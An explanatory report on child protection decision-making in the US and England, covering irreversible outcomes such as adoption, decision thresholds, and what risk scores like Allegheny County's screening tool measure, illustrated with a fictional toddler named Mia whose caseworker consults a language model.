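# How an AI assistant should advise caseworkers on irreversible family decisions

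## The decisions caseworkers make and the AI tools they use

Child protection agencies are public bodies that act when someone suspects a parent or carer of abusing or neglecting a child. In the United States these agencies belong to states or counties, and in England they are the children's services departments of local authorities. Their caseworkers, who are social workers or other officials, visit families, assess how safe a child is, and recommend whether the child should stay at home, live with relatives or foster carers, return to a parent, or be adopted. Courts make the most serious of these decisions, but they rely heavily on the information caseworkers gather and record.

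Caseworkers now use two kinds of software. A predictive risk model calculates a score from a family's administrative records, and some American agencies have consulted these scores for about ten years. A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, writes text in response to a request. Caseworkers mostly use language models for paperwork, but they can also ask one what should happen to a child. Almost all the field evidence on how software affects child protection decisions comes from risk models used at the start of a case. Adoption decisions come at the end, and are made by different people using different information.

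### From the first report to adoption

Most cases begin with a call. Every American state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse or neglect, and anyone else may report it. In a step called screening, a hotline worker records the caller's account, looks up the family's earlier contact with the agency and decides, usually with a supervisor, whether the allegation, if true, would meet the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. American agencies screen out roughly half of all reports and close them without an investigation. In England the report, called a referral, goes to the local authority, where a social worker or manager has one working day to choose a response. Under the Children Act 1989, the authority must make enquiries if it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. In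 both countries the person who screens the report has not met the family and relies on the caller's account and old records.

A caseworker first sees the child in person during the investigation. In the United States, the caseworker visits the home and talks to the child, the parents and people who know them. The caseworker typically has one or two months to decide whether the evidence supports the allegation, but makes a separate judgement much sooner about whether the child is in immediate danger. In England, a social worker leads the enquiry after a discussion with police and health staff. If the enquiry confirms the concerns, a conference of professionals, with the family present, decides whether the child needs a formal protection plan.

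When the danger to a child looks too great to wait for a court order, a police officer in the United States, and in many states a caseworker, may remove the child without one, and a judge reviews the removal within days. Social workers in England cannot do this. The police there may keep a child in a safe place for up to 72 hours; otherwise the local authority needs an emergency protection order from a court, which lasts up to eight days and which the court can extend once, by seven days. Whoever decides at this stage has hours to do so and may know little beyond what the people at the scene have told them.

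Keeping a child away from home against the parents' wishes requires a fuller court order. An American judge first decides whether the abuse or neglect took place, and then where the child will live and what the parents must do to get the child back, such as completing drug treatment. Federal funding for foster care depends on the judge finding that staying at home would be contrary to the child's welfare and that the agency made reasonable efforts to avoid the removal. In England the local authority applies for a care order. The court must find actual or likely significant harm, normally because the parents' care falls short of what a reasonable parent would give, and must then decide whether an order would serve the child's welfare. The law limits the whole case to 26 weeks, which courts can extend. English judges also hear from a children's guardian, a social worker independent of the local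 authority. By this stage the information includes sworn evidence, medical reports and the parents' answers, presented by their lawyers.

The first aim is usually to return the child home, and in the United States this process follows a timetable. A court or review panel reviews the case at least every six months. Within twelve months of the child entering foster care, the court holds a permanency hearing, where the agency presents its long-term plan for the child, such as return to a parent, adoption or guardianship by a relative. The caseworker bases a recommendation on treatment records, drug tests, notes of supervised visits and reports from the child's carers. The judge decides whether to approve the plan. English courts usually settle the long-term plan during the care proceedings. If a child goes home later, either the local authority places the child with the parents while the care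 order stays in force, or a court ends the order.

Adoption against the parents' wishes takes two legal steps in both the United States and England. An American court must first terminate the parents' rights. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence for this, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. Federal law generally requires the agency to ask for termination once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care, though a state may make an exception for a child who lives with a relative. A second court decision makes the adopters the child's legal parents. In England, a senior local authority officer decides that adoption should be the plan. A court can then make a placement order, overriding the parents' refusal if the child's welfare requires it. The court can make the adoption order once the child has lived with the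 adopters for ten weeks. Both countries also have forms of guardianship that give a relative day-to-day authority without ending the parents' legal tie to the child.

### Predictive risk models

Developers build a predictive risk model from several years of past reports to an agency. They link each report to what public databases held about the family on the day of the call, which may include earlier reports, time in jail or use of mental health services. They also record whether a chosen event followed within a set time, such as placement in foster care within two years. A statistical procedure then looks for the weights on those records that best separate the reports where the event followed from those where it did not. When a new call comes in, the software pulls the same kinds of records, applies the weights to estimate the probability of the event, and converts that estimate into a risk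 score, usually from 1 to 20. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which hotline staff in the county around Pittsburgh have used since 2016.

Such a model can use only information that the databases have a field for. They have no field for a grandmother's offer to take the child in, or for how a toddler behaves when her mother enters the room. The model also calculates the score on the day of the call, so the score doesn't reflect a parent's progress in the months afterward.

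Few evaluations of these tools exist. A systematic review by Yu and Rose (2025) found only nine studies describing how agencies had put algorithmic tools into practice. Bull and colleagues (2025) reviewed eleven studies of machine learning models for child protection and rated the risk of bias in every one as high or unclear. Both reviews appear in the National Children's Advocacy Center's annotated bibliography, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026). Chor and colleagues (2025) carried out one of the few studies of later decisions, using records on 12,621 young people in one Midwestern state to predict who would need a programme that helps keep foster placements from breaking down. An agency can withdraw that service, so the decision to offer it is quite different from a decision about adoption.

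England has been much more hesitant. *AI in social work* (Stephenson and Samuel, 2025) describes an 18-month trial that the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care ran in four local authority areas. The models missed, on average, four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of the children they flagged were false alarms. Government guidance from 2024 recommends that only councils with advanced data capacity and technical expertise attempt predictive tools. *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (Local Government Association, 2026) reports a survey that 110 of 151 English authorities answered in November and December 2025. Asked to pick a description of their services, 11 of the 110 chose the one that mentions predictive or prescriptive analytics in support of decisions. The number scoring individual families may well be smaller, because the description also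 covers several other things and forecasting next year's demand for foster homes would count as predictive analytics too.

### Language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It has no fixed list of inputs, so a caseworker can paste in a page of notes or a whole case history, ask anything about it, and get fluent prose back. The answer depends on what the caseworker pasted in and how they worded the question.

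A risk score of 18 refers to a defined event over a defined period, so researchers can later count how often that event occurred. If a language model's summary describes a family as "high risk", nobody has defined the event or the period. That makes the summary harder to check afterwards, even though a sentence is easier to read than a score.

The typical AI product in social work is a note-taker. Magic Notes, from the company Beam, records a meeting and produces a transcript, a summary and a list of suggested actions, following prompts the council has agreed. Other tools answer questions, such as Policy Buddy, which North Yorkshire council and the firm Leading AI built on children's social care law, official guidance and the council's own procedures. Its answers include their sources. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more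 time for care* (2026), such tools can also translate, search complex case histories and identify gaps in the support a family gets.

Paperwork and advice are hard to separate in these products. A list of suggested actions after a home visit is advice, even if the product labels it something else. A summary of a 300-page file determines which facts the caseworker sees first, and practitioners have also found errors in AI-written notes. General-purpose chatbots don't separate paperwork from advice at all, and a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used one, ChatGPT, when drafting a report for a court.

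Social workers' use of AI has grown quickly. In autumn 2024, 21% of 713 social workers who answered a poll by Community Care, a British trade publication, had used AI tools for everyday tasks. By June 2025 the figure was 30% of 861, according to Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* (2025). Respondents to both polls were self-selected, so the rise is more informative than either percentage. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, a research summary from the profession's regulator, Social Work England, reports a spring 2025 survey of 155 social workers in which 40% said they had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% said they had used generative AI without being directed to.

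By the end of 2025, 79% of English authorities in a Local Government Association survey said their children's services team was using AI. Of those, 95% used Copilot, which comes with the Microsoft software that councils already have, 53% used Magic Notes, which they must buy separately, and only 5% named ChatGPT. These are shares of authorities, so a team where two people have tried Copilot counts the same as one where two hundred rely on it. The survey asked managers, so it also misses AI that staff use on their own initiative. Rules have come more slowly. While 74% of authorities had guidance for staff on using AI, just 4% had an AI strategy specific to children's services. The first national guidance for social care in England appeared on 20 November 2026, and the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) describes it as non-statutory.

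American figures are less specific to child protection. The University of Texas at Austin's *Moritz Center for Societal Impact releases full findings from national AI survey* (2026) covers 1,179 social workers who responded between October 2025 and February 2026. Nearly two-thirds used AI in their current role, mostly for correspondence, reports and other documentation. Respondents came from the whole profession, which includes hospital, school and mental health social workers, so the share among child welfare caseworkers could be quite different. The National Association of Social Workers' *National Survey Finds Most Social Workers Already Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agencies' existing systems may have AI built in, so some social workers may also use it without knowing.

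None of these figures shows how many caseworkers ask a language model what to decide. The English authorities reported which tools they use but did not break this down by task, and when the Department for Education opened a call for evidence in March 2026, it said it had limited information on how AI was being used in practice. In the Social Work England survey, 83% of respondents saw potential for AI to reduce administrative work, while 48% saw potential for it to aid decision-making. A companion report, Social Work England's *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025), concludes that AI is not yet reliable at predicting risk or making decisions in children's services.

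One direct comparison slightly complicates that verdict. Wilkins and Benett (2025) gave 581 social workers and ChatGPT the same twelve anonymised referrals and asked them to predict what happened next. They graded the predictions with Brier scores, which measure the gap between a stated probability and what actually happens. ChatGPT did better than the average social worker on eleven of the twelve, though the difference was not statistically significant. So a language model may forecast about as well as a social worker from short written referrals. But referrals come at the very start of a case, and a forecast doesn't determine what should happen to the family.

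### An invented case: Mia

The following case is fictional. It takes place in an American county whose hotline uses a risk score.

Mia is 20 months old. She has lived with her grandmother for nine months, since her mother overdosed while alone with Mia. The mother is now in treatment. The agency has never interviewed the father. The hotline risk score was 18 out of 20.

In five weeks the agency must tell the court whether it plans for Mia to return home or to be adopted. The caseworker has to write the plan, and the judge will decide whether to approve it. Her file contains the hotline record with its score, the removal papers, whatever the treatment programme has sent, and her own notes of visits. Her agency lets staff use an assistant, a language model, for case notes and letters. She gives it the facts of the case and asks which plan to choose.

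## What makes a family decision irreversible

A decision is irreversible if nobody can later undo its main effects, by law or in fact. Mia's caseworker asked the assistant to choose between returning her to her mother and having her adopted, and both plans can meet this definition. Courts almost never undo an adoption. They can undo a return, because the agency can ask to remove Mia again, but that is no help if her mother relapses and Mia dies before anyone visits.

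### Legal finality, lost time and death

Adoption is the clearest example of a legally final decision. In England, it is the only order that ends the legal tie between a child and a birth parent, as the UK Supreme Court (2026) explained in *X and Y*. Parliament lets courts revoke an adoption in one rare situation, when a birth parent adopted the child alone and later married the other birth parent. By contrast, a court can vary or end a special guardianship order, though a parent who asks for this must show a significant change in circumstances.

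American parents usually lose their rights earlier in the process than English parents. An English parent remains a legal parent until the adoption itself, and can ask a court to revoke a placement order if circumstances have changed and the child has not yet moved in with adopters. An American court may terminate the parents' rights before anyone has agreed to adopt the child. In New York, when the US Supreme Court decided *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), termination ended a parent's right to visit or write to the child or ever regain custody. The agency's lawyer pointed to a law that let parents reopen a case on narrow grounds such as fraud, but conceded that no court had used it to set aside a finding of permanent neglect. Some states have since allowed courts to restore parental rights, mostly for older children whom nobody adopted.

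A final order doesn't guarantee a lasting home. X and Y were five and four when they went to live with their adoptive mother in 2012. Nine years later both moved back to their birth mother, and X then went to live with her birth father. In 2023 a court gave each birth parent responsibility for the child living with them, but this did not cancel the adoptions. Warren's *Set in stone* cites an estimate from Adoption UK, a charity for adoptive families, that between 3% and 9% of adoptions break down.

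Other decisions are easy to reverse in law but have lasting effects. A judge could end Mia's stay with her grandmother at a single hearing, but Mia would lose the person who has looked after her for nine of her twenty months. The English Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Re W* (2016), where a child had settled with new carers. It sent the case back for a new hearing with expert evidence on the harm of breaking that bond, according to Stowe Family Law's *Adoption and the nothing else will do test* (2016). Time apart can also damage a child's relationship with an absent parent. In *Strand Lobben and Others v. Norway* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights warned that the effects can be "irremediable".

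The death or serious injury of a child left at home is irreversible, whatever the court ordered. It is also much less likely than a damaged bond, so a caseworker has to weigh a small chance of the worse harm against a large chance of the lesser one.

### Mia's options

The caseworker did not ask about guardianship with the grandmother or a short extension of the current arrangement, and did not say who would adopt Mia. The table lists the options for Mia from easiest to hardest to reverse legally.

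| Option | Can a court reverse it? | What a court could not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Mia stays with her grandmother for now, and the court sets a date for a new decision | Yes, at the next hearing | The months she spends without a settled home or away from her mother |
| She returns to her mother under agency supervision | Yes, by removing her again | Her life or health, if her mother relapses while caring for her |
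| Her grandmother becomes her guardian | Usually, if circumstances change enough | Years of daily life with her mother |
| The court terminates her parents' rights, and she waits for adoption | Rarely | Her contact with her parents during those years |
| Her grandmother or another family adopts her | Almost never | Her early years with her parents and, if strangers adopt her, probably with her grandmother |

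Returning home is near the top of this table, but it carries the greatest danger of death or injury. If Mia's grandmother adopts her, the order is as final as any other adoption order, but Mia keeps the home and the carer she knows. An assistant that recommended return just because adoption is irreversible would overlook both the danger of returning home and the stability Mia would keep if her grandmother adopted her.

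Guardianship isn't automatically the best plan either. The grandmother may be unwell, unwilling to raise another child, or unable to keep Mia safe when her daughter visits. The file has no information on any of this.

### How courts respond to finality

Courts ask for stronger evidence when they cannot correct a mistake later. New York had taken three children from John and Annie Santosky, and state law let a judge terminate the parents' rights on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the agency's case was more likely true than not. In *Santosky*, the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence.

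The majority in Santosky v. Kramer reasoned that a standard of proof determines who bears the risk of error. If a court wrongly terminates parents' rights, it destroys a family unnecessarily. If it wrongly refuses, the child stays in foster care in an "uneasy status quo", and the agency can try again. The agency in the Santoskys' case failed in its first attempt and succeeded in its second. The four dissenters saw New York's lower standard as a good-faith effort to balance the parents' interests against those of the child and the state.

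Clear and convincing evidence is a standard for proving facts. The New York judge had to decide whether the agency had made diligent efforts to help the family, and whether the parents had kept in contact or planned for their children's future. A caseworker can't meet the standard by showing that a model gives a high probability of a later event.

English courts apply a strict test of necessity instead. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of B (a Child) (FC)* (2013), known as *Re B*. Social workers had removed a girl at birth. Her parents visited five days a week, and the supervisors consistently praised them. But her mother had a psychiatric disorder that led her to exaggerate or invent symptoms, and the trial judge found both parents too dishonest and hostile for any protection plan to work. The justices agreed that a court should sever a child's ties to her parents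 only where "nothing else will do". Four of the five upheld the plan for adoption. Lady Hale, who wrote that phrase, dissented because no alternative had been tried.

The phrase "nothing else will do" has since been misunderstood in opposite ways. *Nothing Else Will Do* (McFarlane, 2016), a speech by a Court of Appeal judge, describes social workers and even whole local authorities who took it to mean that the courts opposed adoption. Local Government Lawyer's *Judge criticises regular misunderstanding of Lady Hale's "nothing else will do" adoption comment* reports that another judge found a council had made the opposite mistake by treating adoption as its starting point. The test also does not apply when a court is choosing between two suitable placements, according to Child Protection Resource's *And what do we mean by 'nothing else will do'?*. An English court choosing between a capable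 grandmother and capable adopters would therefore need to compare what each offers the child. An assistant could easily repeat the phrase without explaining these limits, or give it to an American caseworker whose court applies a different test.

*Strand Lobben* is mainly about out-of-date information. Norwegian authorities placed a boy in foster care when he was three weeks old, and just over three years later authorised his foster parents to adopt him. By then his mother had married and had a second child. When a city court upheld the adoption in 2012, the expert reports were two years old, and only one expert had based a report on observing mother and son together, on two occasions. The authorities had allowed so few visits that they had little evidence of how she would care for him. The European Court of Human Rights found, by thirteen votes to four, that Norway had violated the family's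 right to respect for family life.

The ruling did not prohibit adoption against a parent's wishes. A smaller panel of the same court had found no violation in 2017, giving great weight to the boy's need for permanency, as Skivenes (2019) explains in *Child protection and child-centrism*. In *Case of N.S. v. The United Kingdom* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an adoption that a mother had opposed. The lesson for Mia's caseworker is to check how old each piece of evidence is. The hotline score dates from before the mother began treatment, and nobody has interviewed the father.

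### A threshold for severing ties

Lady Hale has written that "a comparatively small risk of really serious harm can justify action", while near-certainty of slight harm might not. Decision theory expresses this idea as a formula. Suppose the caseworker can only return Mia home or sever her ties to her parents, and let p be the probability that a return would be unsafe. Suppose also that an unsafe return does 100 units of harm, a needless severance does 60, and a correct choice does none.

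If Mia returns home, the expected cost is 100 × p. If the court severs the ties, it is 60 × (1 − p), because severance is a mistake only when a return would have been safe. Severance has the lower expected cost when

100p > 60(1 − p), which means p > 60/160, or 37.5%.

In general, the threshold is the harm of a needless severance divided by the combined harm of a needless severance and an unsafe return. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a needless severance is three times as bad as an unsafe return, it rises to 75%.

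No study can show how a child's injury compares with growing up apart from her parents, or whether the parents' loss counts separately from the child's. Someone has to judge. Two caseworkers could agree that the probability of injury is 45% and still recommend opposite plans because they weigh these harms differently. If an assistant recommends one plan without stating how it weighed them, it has made that value judgement for the caseworker without telling her.

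Adding an option can change the answer as much as changing the values. The caseworker's question included only two options, but Mia could stay with her grandmother instead of going home tomorrow if the court declines to sever her ties. This is close to the comparison in *Santosky*, where the children would have remained in foster care. Suppose the harm of staying there when severance was the right choice is only 20, because Mia is safe but has no permanent home. With the harm of needless severance still at 60, the threshold becomes 60/80, or 75%.

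The caseworker can't get p from the hotline score either. A score of 18 out of 20 concerns a different event, and the developers' model calculated it nine months ago.

### What studies of foster care can say about the costs

We can learn little about whether removal helps by comparing children in foster care with children at home, because agencies remove the children in the worst danger. Economists have partly solved this problem. Some agencies assign new cases to investigators more or less by rotation, and some investigators recommend removal more often than others, so similar children have different chances of removal depending on which investigator they get. Researchers can use that difference to estimate how removal affects the children investigators would disagree about.

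Doyle (2007) used this method in Illinois and found that such children, especially older ones, tended to do better if they stayed at home. The outcomes included juvenile delinquency, teenage motherhood and employment. Gross and Baron (2022) used it in Michigan and found instead that foster care improved children's safety and schooling. Most of the Michigan children later went back to their parents, and the gains appeared after they had left care. Helénsdotter (2024) studied court-ordered removals in Sweden and found that they harmed children's health.

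These results can all be right. Each concerns the borderline cases of one system at one time, and an agency that removes children readily has different borderline cases from one that rarely does. The results also depend on what happens after removal, since a short stay in care that gives parents time to recover is very different from years of moving between foster homes. Swedish courts can also remove a child because of the child's own behaviour, such as drug use or crime, and those cases are unlike that of a neglected toddler.

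The studies compare removal with staying at home, and the two American ones mainly followed school-age children. Mia is 20 months old and has already left home. Her caseworker needs to know how adoption, guardianship and a later return compare for children like her, which these studies did not test. An assistant that cited Doyle to argue for return, or Gross and Baron to argue for adoption, would be using evidence about a different decision.

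### When waiting is worth it

The threshold formula uses a single probability and doesn't account for how firm that probability is. This is reasonable if the caseworker must choose today and can never reconsider, but it can be a serious mistake if she can wait and learn more.

Suppose the probability that a return would be unsafe is 40%. With the original harms of 100 and 60, returning Mia has an expected harm of 40 and severance has an expected harm of 36, so severance is slightly better. The 40% might be firm, meaning that nothing the caseworker could learn in the next few months would change it. Or it might be an average of two equally likely situations, one where the mother is recovering well and the probability is 10%, and one where she is hiding a relapse and the probability is 70%.

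If the estimate is firm, waiting achieves nothing. If three months of drug tests would reveal which situation is real, the caseworker can return Mia in the first, with an expected harm of 10, and recommend severance in the second, with an expected harm of 18. The average is 14, compared with 36 for severance today, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay itself does less than 22 in harm. The right action at an estimate of 40% can therefore depend on whether more evidence would change the estimate.

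The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, using the example of building on wild land. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, but a developer who waits can still build later, with better information. They showed that keeping this choice open has a value of its own, often called option value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. A developer who compares only today's expected benefits ignores that value and so will build too soon.

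Judges sometimes reason the same way. In *Re B*, Lord Wilson said that the trial judge might have adjourned the case for a few months if there had been evidence that the parents could learn to cooperate. There was none, and Amelia had already spent two years in foster care, so he saw nothing to gain from more delay. Sometimes the decisive information comes late. The Court of Appeal (2020) described a mother who separated from the father and began a new relationship shortly after a set of family proceedings ended. Everyone involved later agreed that she had undergone "a remarkable transformation".

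### "When unsure, choose the reversible option"

Caution of this kind has official support. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child advises decision-makers to consider measures they can revise, because children's capacities change as they grow. As a rule for Mia's caseworker, the argument has five premises:

1. She does not know which long-term plan is best for Mia.
2. Some of the plans are much harder to undo than others.
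3. Useful information will arrive after the present deadline, and it could change the decision.
4. A reversible arrangement will keep the other plans open until then.
5. The delay will cost less than the caseworker can expect to gain by deciding later.

If all five are true, she should recommend the reversible arrangement for now. The first two are clearly true in Mia's case. The other three depend on what happens during the wait, and critics of the rule have good reasons to doubt them.

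Inaction can also be irreversible. If an agency leaves a child in a dangerous home while it waits for more information, the child may die before the information arrives. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which hotline teams could consult a risk score for some reported families and not for others. The teams investigated about the same share of families either way, but hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. Choosing the right families to visit seems to have prevented injuries. The trial concerned screening, so it can't show whether a child like Mia should return home, but it does show that doing nothing yet is not a safe default. While the decision is pending, Mia would be safer with her grandmother, provided somebody has checked that home.

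Delay also harms young children. Under English law, courts must assume that delay in an adoption decision is generally likely to prejudice the child's welfare. By the end of another year with no decision, that year would make up more than a third of Mia's life. She could also miss the chance of an adoptive family, since adopters may be harder to find for an older child. This objection is weaker for Mia than for a child who is moving between foster homes, because she can stay with the same carer while the adults decide. It would be much stronger if her grandmother could only look after her for a few more weeks.

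The most difficult objection is that temporary arrangements tend to become permanent. In *Strand Lobben*, just over two months after the boy's birth, the authorities already assumed that he would probably grow up in foster care. They allowed his mother six two-hour visits a year, and later four. In a separate opinion that five other judges joined, Judge Ranzoni argued that the real failures had happened in those early years. By the time the city court considered adoption, the boy was so attached to his foster family that new expert reports would probably have made no difference. Similarly, in *Re B*, Lady Hale thought the plan for adoption had been wrong but accepted that adoption was by then "almost certainly" the safest solution for Amelia.

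A temporary order therefore keeps Mia's return possible only if she continues to know her mother. That requires frequent visits, and her mother needs to know exactly what she must achieve and by when. The agency should also interview the father and ask the grandmother how long she can care for Mia, because either answer could add or remove an option. If the caseworker considers an extension, the assistant should ask her about these arrangements and when the court will decide. If Mia sees her mother for only two hours every three months, as the Norwegian boy did, an extension will make adoption more likely even though nobody has decided on it.

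## What a risk score measures

If Mia's county uses a tool like the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model for several other American agencies, her hotline score of 18 out of 20 is an estimate, based on old records, of how likely she was to enter foster care within two years of the call. This is narrower than a measure of how much danger she is in.

### Removal, harm, severity and benefit

The Allegheny tool estimates only the chance that a court will remove the child. A caseworker could misread a high score to mean that someone will probably harm the child, that the harm would be severe, or that the agency could help by stepping in.

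Removal often doesn't correspond to harm. A parent may hurt a child for years without anyone reporting it, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home. The severity of harm is also separate from its likelihood. A toddler whose parents often leave her in a dirty nappy is almost certain to suffer mild neglect, while a toddler who can reach her mother's methadone has a small chance of dying.

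The benefit of an intervention is the expected harm without it minus the expected harm with it. Suppose a parenting programme has one free place and two families want it. Among families like the Adamses, 40 in 100 children would suffer an injury without the programme and 38 would with it. Among families like the Browns, the figures are 20 and 5. A risk model ranks the Adamses higher, but the programme would prevent injuries to 2 in 100 children in families like theirs and 15 in 100 in families like the Browns. Removing a child from home can have a negative benefit even when the child is at high risk, because removal itself does harm.

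### How Allegheny County built its tool

In 2014 the county chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, a health economist in New Zealand, to work out how to make better use of its records. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes the first version, which hotline staff used from August 2016 to November 2018. The team started with 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one report. For each record they assembled more than 800 variables about the child and the other people named in the report, including any welfare benefits and mental health treatment. They kept 112 variables whose link to the outcome passed a statistical cut-off they called "rather arbitrary".

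Version 1 predicted each child's chance of entering foster care within two years if the agency investigated, and the chance of another report within two years if it didn't. Screeners saw the higher score. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the prediction of new reports worked badly, partly because parents in a custody dispute may call the hotline about each other repeatedly. Version 2 dropped that prediction in December 2018 and kept only the one for foster care.

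For version 2, the developers used LASSO, a form of regression that gives a weight of zero to variables that add little. They fitted it to 32,224 records of children whose cases the agency had investigated, and tested it on another 13,577. The resulting model had 126 weighted variables. It added birth records. It dropped welfare benefits and most of the mental health data because agencies had changed how they recorded them.

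Version 1 did not use the current allegation. The developers wanted screeners to weigh the call themselves and use the score for the family's history. Screeners asked for the allegation to count, so version 2 includes its category, such as physical maltreatment or substance abuse by a carer. It still leaves out the caller's account, so a report that a mother overdosed while alone with her baby could produce the same entry as a neighbour's worry about a father's drinking.

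The developers converted probabilities to scores by ranking the children in their data and dividing the ranking into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 means a child's estimated probability is in the top 5%. If a report names several children, the screener sees a result for the whole household that depends on the highest-scoring child.

High and low scores also trigger default decisions. Under the rules described in a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the default is to investigate if a household has a score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16. The screener then sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of the number. The default is not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults. In 2019, when the rules were slightly different, 24% of reports met the high-risk definition, although scores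 of 18 to 20 covered only 15% of the children in the developers' ranking. The share of reports was higher partly because one high-scoring child is enough to flag a household.

The score affects only the screeners' decision about whether to have less serious reports investigated, because Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. Investigators and caseworkers in Allegheny County never see the score, so Mia's caseworker would not have seen the 18 if she had worked there.

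### From a score to a frequency

A risk score of 18 out of 20 is a rank, though it is easily mistaken for a 90% probability. In Allegheny County, it means that the child's estimated chance of removal was higher than that of about 85% of the children in the developers' data. To find out how often children with that score enter foster care, someone has to count how many do.

Douglas County, in the suburbs of Denver, shows its staff these rates beside the score. Its tool uses 460 variables from child protection and welfare records and also predicts placement within 24 months. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that children with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of placement, and those with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance. The table gives these rates as numbers of children, next to the rate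 the Allegheny developers found when they tested version 2.

| County and score | Entered foster care within two years, out of 100 children | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, below 9 | Fewer than 5 | More than 95 |
| Douglas, 20 | About 35 | About 65 |
| Allegheny, 20 | About 55 | About 45 |

In Douglas County, even most children with the highest score stayed out of foster care. The chance of placement is also not proportional to the score. A score of 20 is two and a half times a score of 8, but the chance of placement is at least seven times as high.

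The same score can mean different things in different counties, because their families differ and they remove children at different rates. If Mia lived in Douglas County, her 18 would presumably mean a chance below 35%. In Allegheny County the chance could be higher, though probably below 55%. An assistant that doesn't know which tool produced the score, or what happened to other children who received it, should not give a percentage.

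Developers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which can't be used to answer this question either. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who entered foster care had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. A coin toss would achieve 50%, and Allegheny's version 2 achieved 76%. The developers first reported about 77% for version 1, then discovered that they had put some siblings in both the data for building the model and the data for testing it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives the corrected figure as 70%. These percentages measure only how well the model ranks children, not the chance that a high-scoring child will enter foster care or the share of predictions that come true. A model can rank children well while overstating the risk to all of them.

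### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The developers would have preferred to predict harm itself, but deaths and near-deaths were too rare. In almost five years of data, they found only 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a report. For the less serious reports that the tool covers, the agency's findings on whether abuse had occurred were not meaningful enough to use. They used removal as a proxy, the recorded event that a model predicts in place of the outcome people care about, because it was frequent and indicated that somebody had been seriously worried about the child.

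Removal also depends on what the agency does. To estimate the danger a child would face without any help, the developers would have needed records of children the agency left alone after a report. No such records exist, because the agency investigated about half of the children, then offered services to some families and removed children from others. This is related to the selective labels problem, which also makes an assistant's advice hard to test. The score estimates how often children with similar records entered foster care when the agency investigated and then responded as it did between 2010 and 2016.

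The county argues that removal is "reasonably independent" of its agency, because a judge makes the decision and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. This is only partly convincing, because a judge can refuse to remove a child but rules only on families that the county has brought to court. The county decides which families to investigate, and has used the score to decide since 2016. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that critics have "valid concerns" that such a model may predict the system's response instead of the underlying risk.

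To check whether the scores also track harm, the developers linked them to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. In the version 1 data, 3.14% of children whose highest score was 20 had visited the hospital because of a physical assault, about 17 times the 0.18% rate among children whose highest score was 1. But roughly 97 of every 100 children with the top score had no such visit on record. The count included visits from before the report, so 3.14% isn't a forecast.

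For version 2, the developers looked at hospital visits after a report. The odds of an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high for children in high-risk reports as for other children. As a check, they repeated the calculation for cancer, which abuse doesn't cause. Across all children, the link with cancer was weak enough to be chance. But among children who were not Black, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer and 1.60 for abusive injury. The cancer estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that part of the link between scores and injuries could have another explanation, such as which families use that hospital.

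The scores are a much weaker guide to the worst outcomes. In version 2, each extra point was associated with an average increase of 0.074 per 1,000 in a child's chance of later dying or nearly dying from maltreatment. Ten extra points would correspond to less than one additional death or near-death per 1,000 children. On these figures, a high score can justify a visit, which is a small burden compared with a death, but it can't justify telling a judge that a child is likely to die at home.

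The county has blurred the difference between removal and harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years", while the county's 2024 research summary describes a safety problem serious enough for a judge to order the child's removal. An assistant that searched the web for the tool could easily repeat the web page's wrong definition to a caseworker.

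None of these figures measure the benefit of intervening. The developers also warn that theirs is "a prediction model and not a causal model", and that even researchers can't interpret the weights on individual variables. If two variables overlap, the method may keep one and drop the other, regardless of which matters more in the family's life. A caseworker therefore can't use the weights to work out why a child is at risk or what would make the child safer.

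### The ACLU audit

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation of statisticians, audited the tool and published their results in 2023. The county gave them its historical data, the weights for several versions of it, and three months of scores from early 2021. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that the developers treated policy decisions as technical choices, and that the public had little chance to debate them.

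One of those choices was to give each household a single result. The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, who has the lowest score, but the whole household falls under the high-risk protocol because of the teenager's score. In the historical data, this rule would have labelled 33% of households with a Black member as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Screeners saw a household result, but the developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children. Some measures of accuracy were worse when the auditors tested the tool on households.

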